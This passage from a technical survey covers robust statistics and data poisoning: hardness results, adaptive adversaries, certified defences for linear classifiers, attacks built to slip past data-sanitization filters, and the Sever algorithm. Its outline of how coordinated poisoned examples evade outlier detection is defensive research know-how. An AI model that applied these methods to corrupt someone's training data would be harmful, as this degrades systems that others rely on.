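These theorems show that certifying a property of the data is hard, but a learner might find the mean without certifying anything. Hopkins and Li also have one theorem about estimation itself, which states that no efficient algorithm can achieve an error much below √ε for all distributions resilient enough to allow it. The theorem assumes a stronger hypothesis, in which the graph has essentially only one small set with low expansion. They know of no technique that would refute this hypothesis, but other researchers had not studied it before. In late 2025, the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* still listed a direct proof of hardness for bounded moments as an open problem.

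The small-set expansion hypothesis is closely related to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient algorithms can approximate certain constraint problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). This does not prove the small-set expansion hypothesis, which implies the conjecture but is not known to follow from it. *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani, 2010) showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger form of the conjecture, in which the hard instances must also satisfy a mild expansion condition.

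Refuting the conjecture would also have refuted the hypothesis, and the new proof rules that out. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and small-set expansion appears in none of their titles. The hypothesis therefore still appears to be open, and the hardness results that depend on it remain conditional.

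### Does it help the adversary to see the samples?

An adversary that sees the samples can exploit coincidences in them. Suppose a learner draws 2,000 values uniformly from an unknown set and estimates the set's size from the number of repeated values. If the set has a million members, the learner should see about two repeats. An adversary that can delete 1% of the sample after seeing it can remove every repeat, which makes the set look much larger. An adversary that must choose which values to suppress before the sample is drawn hardly changes the number of repeats.

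Blanc and Valiant's remedy is to collect a much larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary sees the large sample but does not know which points the learner will use, so it cannot target the few coincidences that matter. They prove that this works for every type of corruption in their framework with a large sample of order n⁴(ln D)²/τ⁴, where n is the original sample size, D is the number of values to which the adversary can change a point, and τ is the permitted change in the probability of success.

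For n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and an adversary that only deletes points, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples, so the theorem is more useful for theory than for practice. Some increase is unavoidable. In the set-size problem with m possible values, about √m samples are enough against an adversary that commits in advance, but the learner needs about m if the adversary sees the sample first. The filter doesn't need this conversion because its guarantees already cover strong contamination.

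The dependence on D matters when the data can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can identify even when an adversary adds points without seeing the sample. If the adversary sees the sample first, no amount of data is enough. They call their example somewhat contrived, but it proves that the equivalence cannot hold without some limit on the domain.

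At the other extreme, an adversary gains almost nothing from seeing the samples when the learner only has to decide between two known distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that the learner then needs a similar number of samples whether or not the adversary sees them, after a slight adjustment to the corruption fraction.

An adversary can choose which examples to corrupt under nasty noise but not under malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, by Blanc and three co-authors, proves that this choice hardly matters for efficient algorithms that must work for every distribution of inputs. If such an algorithm reaches error e under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm reaches about e + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

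For a fixed input distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. For example, some classification problems are efficiently learnable with malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm gets even 51% of its predictions right with nasty noise at rate η/1,000. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output does not change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. Other algorithms can extract information from such pairs, because the adversary must have supplied at least one of the two examples.

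Weakening the adversary further can remove the error floor. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) studies an adversary weaker than a Huber adversary because it cannot tailor its corruptions to the random noise in the data. For some noise distributions, an efficient algorithm's error then falls to zero as the sample grows.

### Empirical sensitivity and privacy

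All the guarantees so far compare the estimate with the true mean. In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ask how far corruption can move the estimate from what it would have been on the clean sample. For example, if an adversary changes one of 10,000 points from a one-dimensional Gaussian, the usual guarantee only places the medians before and after the change within about 0.01 of the true mean, but the change typically moves the median by about 0.0001.

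For a d-dimensional Gaussian, any estimator whose error on clean data is of the optimal order √(d/n) must have an empirical sensitivity of at least order

ε + √(εd/n).

The second term arises even if the adversary only replaces a random share ε of the points with fresh clean ones. An accurate estimate has to vary by about √(d/n) from one clean sample to another, and replacing a share ε of the points produces a share ε of that variance, which shifts the estimate by about √(εd/n). With d = 10,000, a million points and ε = 0.0001, the second term is 0.001, ten times the first.

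Against such harmless resampling, the ordinary mean has a sensitivity of order √(εd/n) and avoids the first term. An adversary that sees the data and replaces points as it likes makes the first term unavoidable. When at most order √n points are corrupted, the proof also covers a stochastic adversary, which replaces random points with draws from a different distribution fixed in advance, without seeing the data. When more points are corrupted, the proof uses an adversary that reacts to each sampled point.

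A computationally inefficient estimator matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best efficient estimator that Iverson and colleagues describe has a sensitivity of about ε + √(ε√(d/n)), which is 0.003 in the example instead of 0.001. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can do better.

Differential privacy also requires limited sensitivity. An algorithm is differentially private with parameter γ if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^γ. In 2023 Hopkins, Kamath, Majid and Narayanan proved that robust estimators can be converted into private ones. The construction, described in the University of Washington notes, scores each possible answer by the number of records one would have to change before the robust estimator gave roughly that answer. The private algorithm then picks an answer at random, with a probability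 that falls exponentially with the score. Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, which keeps the algorithm private. Moving a robust estimator far from the truth takes many changes, so distant answers have high scores and the algorithm rarely picks them. The conversion can take exponential time, and it generally needs a sample that grows with d, because in high dimensions distant answers vastly outnumber close ones.

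Privacy also implies some robustness. Changing k records multiplies a private algorithm's probability of giving a bad answer by at most e^(kγ). If γ = 0.1 and the algorithm fails on clean data with a probability of one in a million, an adversary that changes 50 records can raise that probability to at most about 1.5 in 10,000.

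## Certified defences for classifiers trained on poisoned data

The guarantees for robust means hold for whole families of distributions, and most leave their constants unspecified. Someone who trains a spam filter wants to know how high an attacker could push the error for one particular dataset and defence. Trying known attacks gives only a lower bound, since a cleverer attacker might do more harm. In *Certified Defenses*, Steinhardt and colleagues compute an approximate upper bound, or certificate, on the loss that any attack of a given size could cause.

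The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. The defender removes suspicious examples, a step known as data sanitization, and then fits a linear classifier to the rest.

### Sphere, slab and oracle

Each example has an input x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the class centres, the mean inputs of the two classes, and let μ_y be the centre that matches an example's label. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters:

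- The sphere filter keeps an example if x lies within a distance r of μ_y.
- The slab filter considers only the line through the two centres. It keeps an example if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| is at most s, which means that x, projected onto that line, falls close enough to μ_y.

In the experiments, the defender applies both filters and sets each cut-off at the 70th percentile of the clean data. This is strict, since each filter alone discards 30% of the clean examples.

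The sphere and slab filters remove different poisoned examples. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each class is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the centres are 6 units apart. Clean inputs lie about 100 units from their centre, so the sphere needs a radius of about 100 to keep them. A poisoned example can then sit 94 units beyond the centre of the opposite class and still pass the sphere filter. The slab filter removes this example because its cut-off along the line between the centres is only 1.04 units, but it imposes no limit in the other 9,999 directions.

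Both filters depend on the class centres, which are averages that an attacker can shift. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore analyse two defenders. The oracle defender knows the true centres, so the attacker cannot change its filters. The other defender estimates the centres from the poisoned training set. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes a practical counterpart of the oracle, a defender that fits the filters to a clean dataset the attacker cannot alter. The attacker may still know the fitted filters.

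### One formula for every attack

The classifier is trained with the hinge loss, ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where θ is its weight vector. This loss is 0 for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for a misclassified one. The average hinge loss is therefore at least the error rate, so an upper bound of 0.07 on the average loss limits the error rate to 7%.

Let C(θ) be the average loss on the clean training examples, and let θ̂ be the defender's final weights. The derivation has four steps.

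1. Replace the test loss of θ̂, which nobody can compute in advance, with C(θ̂).
2. Add the total loss on the poisoned examples, divided by n. No loss is negative, so the sum is at least C(θ̂).
3. Treat θ̂ as the weights that minimise this sum, since training minimises the loss on the data that pass the filters. The most harmful attack then produces a value M, the maximum over permitted attacks of the minimum over θ.
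4. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the defender commits to θ first and the attacker replies. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the result is at least M.

Once θ is fixed, the attacker's best reply is to put all εn examples at the point of the permitted region F where the loss is highest. The sum from step 2 becomes

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in F.

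For every θ, U(θ) is a valid upper bound on M, so a defender who finds a θ with a low U(θ) has limited the damage from all permitted attacks without having to anticipate specific ones.

In the Gaussian example, a θ of length 1 that points from one centre to the other has a clean loss C(θ) of about 0.01. With the sphere filter alone, the worst permitted example has a loss of about 98, so at ε = 0.03 the poison adds 2.9 to U(θ). No other θ brings U(θ) below 1, the loss of a classifier that ignores its input, so the sphere filter certifies nothing here. When the defender adds the slab filter, even the worst permitted example lies 1.96 units on the correct side of the boundary and has a loss of 0. U(θ) is then about 0.01, however much poison the attacker adds.

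### Computing the bound and a matching attack

The lowest value of U is the best certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues search for this value with an online learning algorithm, which updates its answer after each new example. The algorithm starts from θ = 0 and repeats the following steps εn times.

1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. Use that example to compute U(θ), and record the lowest value so far.
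3. Add the example to a candidate attack.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that most reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example.

For a dataset of 13,007 images and 30% poison, this takes about 3,900 rounds. The algorithm then returns an upper bound on M and an attack of the permitted size. The loss this attack forces on the defender is a lower bound on M, because the worst attack is at least as harmful.

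A general theorem about online learning limits the gap between the two bounds. A learner's regret is the gap between its average loss over all rounds and the average loss of the best fixed θ, chosen with hindsight. For convex losses, suitable gradient steps drive the regret towards zero as the rounds accumulate. In this algorithm, the learner's average loss is the average of the values of U, so the lowest recorded value can't exceed it. The best fixed θ is the classifier the defender would train on the clean data plus the candidate attack. The certificate therefore exceeds the loss from the candidate attack by at most the regret.

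Convexity means that the loss at the midpoint between two settings of θ is at most the average of the losses at those settings. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex, but the loss of a neural network is not. Without convexity, the gradient steps can get stuck at a poor θ, and the swap in step 4 of the derivation can leave a permanent gap. Training may also fail to find the minimum assumed in step 3.

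Even with a convex loss, the two bounds meet only for the training loss, which includes the loss on poisoned examples. A classifier may fit the clean data well and incur most of its training loss on the poisoned examples, which don't count towards test error. The actual test error can therefore be well below the certificate.

When the defender estimates the centres, the region F depends on the attack. The attacker then has to choose its examples jointly, because they affect the filters they must pass. Steinhardt and colleagues use semidefinite programming to solve this harder problem for a linear classifier with the sphere and slab filters, and otherwise run the same algorithm.

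### Where the two assumptions can fail

Step 1 assumes that the loss on clean training examples is close to the loss on fresh ones. This has to hold for the classifier trained on the poisoned data, which may be unusual. The assumption is plausible when examples far outnumber features, and a penalty on large weights makes it more so. It is less safe when features outnumber examples, because a linear classifier can then fit the training set closely and still do badly on new data.

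Under this assumption, the certificate also applies only to test data from the same distribution as the clean data, and only to the average loss over that distribution. An attacker who wants just one particular email misclassified could still succeed when the average loss is 0.07.

The second assumption enters at step 3. The filters discard some clean examples before training, but C(θ) includes them as if they had been kept. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that these clean outliers have little effect on the model. But suppose the filters remove a small group of clean emails in a second language. The classifier never learns to handle them, so its loss on them may be high, and the formula does not account for this.

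The derivation also considers only poison inside the permitted region. This limits the result when the defender uses estimated centres, because an example outside the region can shift the centres before the defender discards it. The restriction has no effect for an oracle defender, who discards everything outside the region. A conference reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues asked them to explain why attacks outside the region are not a concern.

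### Two image datasets

MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels each. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. A linear classifier trained on clean data gets about 1% of either dataset wrong.

With 30% poison, the test error under the oracle defence stayed at or below 4% on both datasets for the candidate attacks. The certificates limit the hinge loss to 0.07 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.10 for Dogfish. If the two assumptions hold, no attack of this size can push the error above 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish.

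When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. For two balanced classes, guessing would give an error of 50%.

This collapse happens largely because the poison shifts the estimated class centres. With 30% poison, if the classes are equal in size and all the poison carries the same label, it makes up 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the examples with that label. The estimated centre of that class then moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison. This also turns the line between the two centres, so the slab filter restricts a direction that matters less and leaves the important one open. The sphere filter is harder to distort. With 3% poison, the share is only 5.7% and the centres barely move. Steinhardt and colleagues found that no attack at such low levels could do much damage on either image dataset.

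A defender could try replacing the plain averages with the robust estimators described earlier, but most of their guarantees hold only when well under 37.5% of the data is corrupted.

### Why text is harder to protect

The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 film reviews, which the classifier has to label as favourable or unfavourable. Each review becomes a list of counts for 89,527 words. The error on clean data was 12%. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised it to 23%, even though the oracle defender knew the true centres.

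Steinhardt and colleagues suspected that the number of features and the separation between the classes explain the difference. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured class separation on several datasets in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They trained linear classifiers without any defence, added 3% poison with the best attacks then available, and computed two ratios along the direction that the clean classifier uses. The first is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes, and the second is the same distance divided by the width of the region where poison may lie. The datasets include Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and Adult, a set of census records.

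| Dataset | Error on clean data | Rise in error, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Error on clean data is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary makes the dataset almost perfectly separable, yet it remains just as easy to poison. The Adult dataset is hard to classify even when clean, but poisoning adds little to the error.

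The formula for U suggests why the two ratios matter. If θ is scaled so that the class means lie at +1 and −1, and the permitted region extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, then the region on Enron is 200 units wide and the worst permitted example has a loss of about 101. At ε = 0.03, poison can add about 3 to the bound, which makes it useless. On MNIST-1-7 the region is less than 9 units wide, and poison adds about 0.16. The spread affects the other term, C(θ). When the spread is large compared with the separation, many clean examples lie near the boundary, so C(θ) is high unless the weights are large, and large weights increase the loss of the worst poison.

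Suya and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for linear classifiers in general, equal to the clean classifier's loss plus ε times the worst loss in the permitted region. They also worked out the best possible attack exactly for a simplified classifier on one-dimensional Gaussian classes. This attack weakens as the classes move apart or the permitted region shrinks. Across a handful of real datasets, they found a correlation between these two factors and vulnerability to poisoning. In a preliminary test on MNIST-1-7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also changed the vulnerability gradually, which makes a causal link more likely.

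Filters help by shrinking the permitted region. When Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters to the Enron dataset, the separation between the classes rose from 0.01 to 0.11 of the region's width. The attacks still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without filters. Filters of this kind cannot move the classes further apart, and the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. If the centres in the Gaussian example were 1.18 apart instead of 6, a poisoned example could pass the slab filter while lying on the wrong side of the midpoint.

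The sphere filter is also weak on text because its radius has to allow for variation in tens of thousands of word counts, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. An attacker can therefore move a poisoned point the full radius from its class centre by changing only the counts of words that the classifier relies on. The slab filter does not prevent this unless the change lies along the direction between the two class centres.

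### What a certificate is for

The algorithm takes the clean data as an input, and the oracle version also needs the true centres, so a defender can't use it to derive a guarantee for a model trained on a suspect dataset. A defender who had these inputs for that dataset could simply train on the clean data. The certificate is useful earlier, when someone is designing a system. For example, a company that plans to retrain its spam filter on mail from the public might have a collection of emails it trusts. It can compute U on that collection, compare several filters or classifiers, and abandon any design that the candidate attack already breaks.

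Two reviewers of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues worried that readers would overestimate what the results show. One noted that "certificate" has a stronger meaning in complexity theory. The other argued that a failed attack does not show that a model is robust. The second reviewer is right about the candidate attack, because its failure alone does not prove that other attacks would fail. A low value of U is stronger evidence, because it covers every attack of the given size if the two assumptions hold, but only for the filters, loss function and type of classifier used in the calculation.

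Later certificates avoid the two approximations by following the training procedure step by step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes guaranteed upper bounds for models trained by gradient descent. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact worst case, but so far only for small linear models with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples.

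### Attacks that anticipate the filters

Many published poisoning attacks were designed without considering defences, and ordinary filters stop them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested how well five automated filters protect linear classifiers against an attacker who plans for the filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The others discard examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that deviate from the few directions in which most of the data vary.

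Each defence removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add up to 3% poison. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, but had to get past all five defences with the same poison. None of the older attacks Koh and colleagues tried managed this. Their new attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The error rose from about 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed on MNIST-1-7.

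This ranking agrees with the previous year's certificates, which offered good protection for the two image datasets and none for the two text datasets. The comparison is informal, because those certificates assumed stricter filters and, in the oracle case, true centres. These differences may explain why 3% poison now did more damage on Dogfish than 30% had done against the strict oracle filters, although the stronger attack could also be responsible.

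Koh and colleagues trace the failure to how outlier detection works. A detector flags examples that look unlike the rest, which suits faults that arise independently. An attacker, however, chooses all the poisoned examples together and can ensure that none stands out. The trained model may also fit the poisoned examples well, so discarding examples with a high loss is not a reliable remedy.

On Enron with the sphere filter, stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights) generally made the classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits the influence of any single example. The more constrained model was less able to fit both the few poisoned examples and the clean ones, so it fitted the clean ones less well.

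The experiments favour the attacker by assuming knowledge of the whole training set, which few real attackers have, and by leaving out human readers, who might notice that the poisoned emails are not written in grammatical sentences. Exact knowledge of the defender's training procedure mattered less. When the defender switched to a different loss function or a cruder training algorithm, the attacks still worked against every filter except the one based on loss.

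Koh and colleagues conclude that "simple data sanitization defenses fail", and they doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, an adversary can shift the average, as the scattered outliers in the earlier 10,000-dimensional example did, even if the defender has a perfect model of the clean distribution.

They also consider changing what the classifier minimises. If training could minimise the number of errors directly, 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data. This is because the best classifier for the clean data makes at most 3 extra errors on the poisoned examples, and the trained classifier can make no more errors in total. The actual increase on Enron was 21 points, because the hinge loss has no upper limit and a few poisoned examples can outweigh many clean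 ones. However, minimising errors directly is computationally hard in general, and a bounded substitute for the hinge loss would not be convex, so an attacker could try to steer training towards a bad local minimum.

They favour provable security under a clearly stated threat model, based on robust estimators designed to detect outliers acting together. Diakonikolas and colleagues had just extended these estimators to classification and regression in *Sever*, which they tested against attacks of this kind.

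## Sever: robust training for regression and classification

Sever searches for outliers that jointly affect a trained model. It takes an ordinary training procedure, such as least-squares regression or a support vector machine (SVM, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss), and applies the filter used for robust mean estimation to the examples' gradients.

### Filtering after training, not during it

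Since the gradient of the true loss (the average loss under the clean distribution) is a mean, a learner could run gradient descent and call a robust mean estimator at every step. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this works, but it is slow. Each step has to process the whole training set, while a step of stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples. The method also does not keep track of which points it removed at one step, so it has to find them again at the next.

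Sever runs its filter after training has converged. The average gradient over the training set is then close to zero, since otherwise the learner could still reduce the loss, so the inliers' gradients must offset any pull from the outliers. If the gradients vary too much in some direction, the filter removes points, on average at least as many outliers as inliers, and the learner trains again. If they don't, the average gradient over the training set must be close to the average under the clean distribution, by the same reasoning as in the certificate lemma, so the clean average is also close to zero.

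In practice, Sever usually needs only a few training runs. It needs only the final parameters from the learner, so it can use any existing optimised software for the problem.

### The algorithm

Let fᵢ(w) be the loss of a model with parameters w on example i, and let σ² bound the variance of the clean gradients in every direction.

1. Train on the remaining examples to obtain w.
2. Compute each example's gradient ∇fᵢ(w) and subtract the average of all the gradients.
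3. Put these centred gradients into a matrix, one per row, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ, the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
5. If the average score is at most a constant times σ², output w and stop.
6. Otherwise draw a cut-off at random between 0 and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and return to step 1.

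For least-squares regression, fᵢ(w) = ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and the gradient is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, the prediction error times the input. Training means solving Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0, which gives

ŵ = (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The average gradient at ŵ is exactly zero, so centring changes nothing and the score is

τᵢ = (ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² (v·xᵢ)².

An example scores highly if the model fits it badly and its input also lies far out along v.

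Diakonikolas and colleagues designed an attack for their experiments that makes least squares return ŵ = 0, so that the model predicts 0 for every input. It adds outliers that cancel the clean data's sum Σyᵢxᵢ. Suppose there are 5,000 clean examples whose inputs have 500 standard Gaussian coordinates, and y = w\*·x for a true parameter vector w\* of length 1. Ignoring sampling error, the clean sum is 5,000w\*. The attacker adds 100 outliers with x = 22.4w\* and y = −2.24. Each adds about −50w\* to the sum, so all 100 bring it to zero.

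Several natural checks miss these outliers:

- Their inputs have length 22.4, the typical length of a clean input in 500 dimensions.
- Their loss at ŵ = 0 is 2.5, and about 127 clean examples have a higher one.
- Their gradients have length 50, and about as many clean gradients are longer.

But the outliers' gradients all point along w\*. Their projection onto that direction is 50, so each outlier scores 2,500. A clean example's projection is −y², so its score is y⁴. That score averages 3 and exceeds 2,500 only if y is more than seven standard deviations from its mean. The first round removes all 100 outliers and about six clean examples, and retraining then recovers w\*.

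### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem holds under strong contamination and requires a set of inliers, at least a share 1 − ε of the training set, that meets two conditions at every permitted w:

- The variance of the inliers' gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
- The average of the inliers' gradients is within σ√ε of the true gradient.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the true loss. A point is a δ-approximate critical point if no small move within the permitted region reduces the loss at a rate faster than δ. Away from the region's edges, this means the gradient's length is at most δ. The term γ is the learner's own imprecision, which is zero for exact least squares. The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the bound, but it affects how much data the two conditions require. If all gradients are bounded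 and vary smoothly with w, a sample of order d/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors and the constants of the problem.

If the true loss is convex, a small slope limits how much better any other model can be. Along the straight line from the output w to the best parameters w\*, the loss initially falls at a rate of at most δ, and convexity means it never falls faster later. The excess loss is therefore at most δ times the distance from w to w\*, or O((σ√ε + γ)r) if the permitted region has radius r.

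A strongly convex loss gives a better bound, because its slope rises by at least some ξ > 0 per unit of distance. This means that w\*, where the slope is zero, is at most δ/ξ away, and the excess loss is O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ). If σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, the slope is at most 0.1, ignoring constants. With ξ = 1, the excess loss is then at most 0.01, while convexity alone allows an excess loss of 1 if w\* could be 10 units away.

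Regression does not fit this theorem directly, since the gradients vary more the further w is from w\* and no single small σ works everywhere. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by calling Sever repeatedly, each time on a smaller ball around the previous answer. The final parameters are within O(√ε) of w\* if the noise has variance 1 and the inputs have bounded fourth moments and a variance that is not too small in any direction. The proof uses d⁵/ε² samples, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 500 features and ε = 0.01.

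For SVMs and logistic regression, about d/ε samples are enough, but the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01 this is 0.32 before constants, which is a weak guarantee because a classifier that ignores its input has a hinge loss of only 1. The exponent depends on how long the proof allows w to be. The best w may be very long, which would make the bound r√ε useless, so the proof limits its length to r = ε^(−1/4). This limit increases the loss only on inputs within ε^(1/4) of the decision boundary, and the theorem assumes that at most a share of order ε^(1/4) of inputs lies that close. With this r, the bound r√ε is also ε^(1/4), so both losses are of the same order.

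### Critical points of non-convex models

The main theorem does not assume convexity, so in principle it covers neural networks. But a critical point of a non-convex loss can be a bad model. For example, suppose a model predicts y as abx, where a and b are adjustable numbers. At a = b = 0, the gradient is zero for every possible example. If training stops there, every score is zero and Sever removes nothing. This outcome satisfies the theorem even though the model predicts 0 for every input.

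Gradient descent from a random start would rarely stop at exactly that point, but many non-convex losses also have poor local minima where it can stop. The theorem guarantees only that the output is nearly a critical point of the clean loss, so outliers may still influence which critical point training reaches. The two conditions on the inliers must also hold throughout the permitted region, and nobody can check this by looking at one trained model.

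### From the theorem to the experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever that their theorem does not cover. It removes the highest-scoring fraction p of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, with no random cut-off and no stopping test. The user does not need to know σ but has to set p from an estimate of ε, and the algorithm discards data even when there are no outliers.

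The experimenters compared Sever with six alternatives. One removes no data points. Four others, like Sever, train a model, score the data points and remove some, but each uses a different score: the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. The sixth is RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data. The experimenters gave RANSAC an unfair advantage by reporting the lowest error that any of its models achieved.

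#### Regression

The first task was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The drug discovery dataset has 4,084 examples with 410 features each, which the model uses to predict protein activity levels. Each defence ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 of the data in each round, so it discarded about twice as many points as there were outliers.

With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. This was 0.19 above the clean error, a modest improvement on the best alternative's 0.28. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the remaining outliers more influence.

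When there were few outliers, every method had a lower error than the error on the original data, apparently because the dataset already contained some natural outliers that all of them removed. Sever's error stayed fairly small even when the experimenters tuned the attack to increase it as much as possible.

#### Classification

For SVMs, the outliers came from the attack algorithm that Koh and colleagues developed in 2018. On synthetic data with 500 features, the error without outliers was 5.8%. With 1.5% outliers, the worst attack on the loss-based defence raised the error above 30%. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05% across all attacks with up to 3% outliers.

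The Enron spam dataset had 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features, and the experimenters tried 96 settings of the attack. With 1% outliers, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The error on clean data was about 3%. No single attack defeated all the other methods, so a defender who knew which attack was coming could have picked a method that worked.

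With 3% outliers and two rounds of removal, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error never exceeded 7% under 42 of the 48 attacks examined at this level. The other six did much more damage because some of their outliers were hidden in the first round.

With the hinge loss, outliers can go undetected in one round of Sever and damage the model in a later one. The gradient of the loss is −yx when y(w·x) is below 1 and zero otherwise, so outliers that the model classifies correctly with a large enough margin have no gradient. Suppose one group of outliers shifts the model so that a second group has y(w·x) = 1.5. The second group then has no effect on the model and gets a low score. After Sever removes the first group and retrains, y(w·x) for the second group might fall to −0.5. Its gradients are then nonzero, so it damages the new model, but Sever can also detect it.

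A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. The experimenters also lowered p, so the total amount removed stayed about the same and the gain came from retraining more often. But they chose the third round after seeing the failures, and an attacker might be able to hide outliers in more layers than the defender has rounds. They took the worst case from a fixed family of attacks, which is weaker evidence than searching for the best attack on Sever.

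Sever also relies on the clean gradients having no direction of very large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues found this held for their datasets, but note that real data often have a few such directions. The top singular vector may then reflect ordinary variation in the clean gradients, while the outliers lie in a direction where the clean gradients vary less.

### Robust gradient descent

At about the same time, *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) developed a method that robustly estimates the gradient at every step, which Sever avoids doing. For contaminated data, the method uses the dimension-halving algorithm of Lai and colleagues, and its guarantee assumes Huber contamination.

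Gradient descent tolerates inaccurate gradients if they improve as it approaches the solution. Suppose the error of the estimated gradient at θ is at most α‖θ − θ\*‖ + β, where θ\* is the best parameter vector. If α is small compared with the curvature of the loss, each step multiplies the distance to θ\* by some factor c < 1 and adds an error of order β. After t steps, the distance is at most

cᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ\*‖ + β/(1 − c).

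With c = 0.8, twenty steps shrink the initial distance to about 1%, and the remaining error is at most 5β. The proof uses a fresh batch of data at each step to keep the steps independent, but Prasad and colleagues regard this as a way to simplify the analysis.

For linear regression, the resulting error is of order σ√(ε log d), where σ² is now the variance of the noise in y. When θ\* is long, gradient descent is much more accurate than a one-step robust estimate of the mean of yx, which equals θ\* if the inputs have identity covariance. The variance of yx grows with the length of θ\*, and so does the error of the one-step estimate, whereas the gradients vary less as θ approaches θ\*.

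In simulations with 10% outliers, this was the only method whose error did not grow with the dimension d. But simply pruning inputs by length would have found these outliers, because their inputs were d times as long as clean inputs. In a more realistic test, Prasad and colleagues covered parts of face images with ten randomly placed blocks and reconstructed each face by regression from 20 standard components. The error was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competitor, 0.21 for ordinary least squares, and 0.05 for a reconstruction from the uncovered image.

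Robust gradient descent needs weaker assumptions about the data than Sever, because each w may have its own set of well-behaved inliers, while Sever's proof needs one set that works for every w. Diakonikolas and colleagues still prefer Sever in practice because it is faster and works with existing training software. Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of the link between the two problems, showing that if the gradients are resilient at every w, a learner can limit the excess loss, though not always at the best possible rate. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) extends the approach to second derivatives, which the learner also has to estimate robustly.

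### Regression when the inputs are stretched

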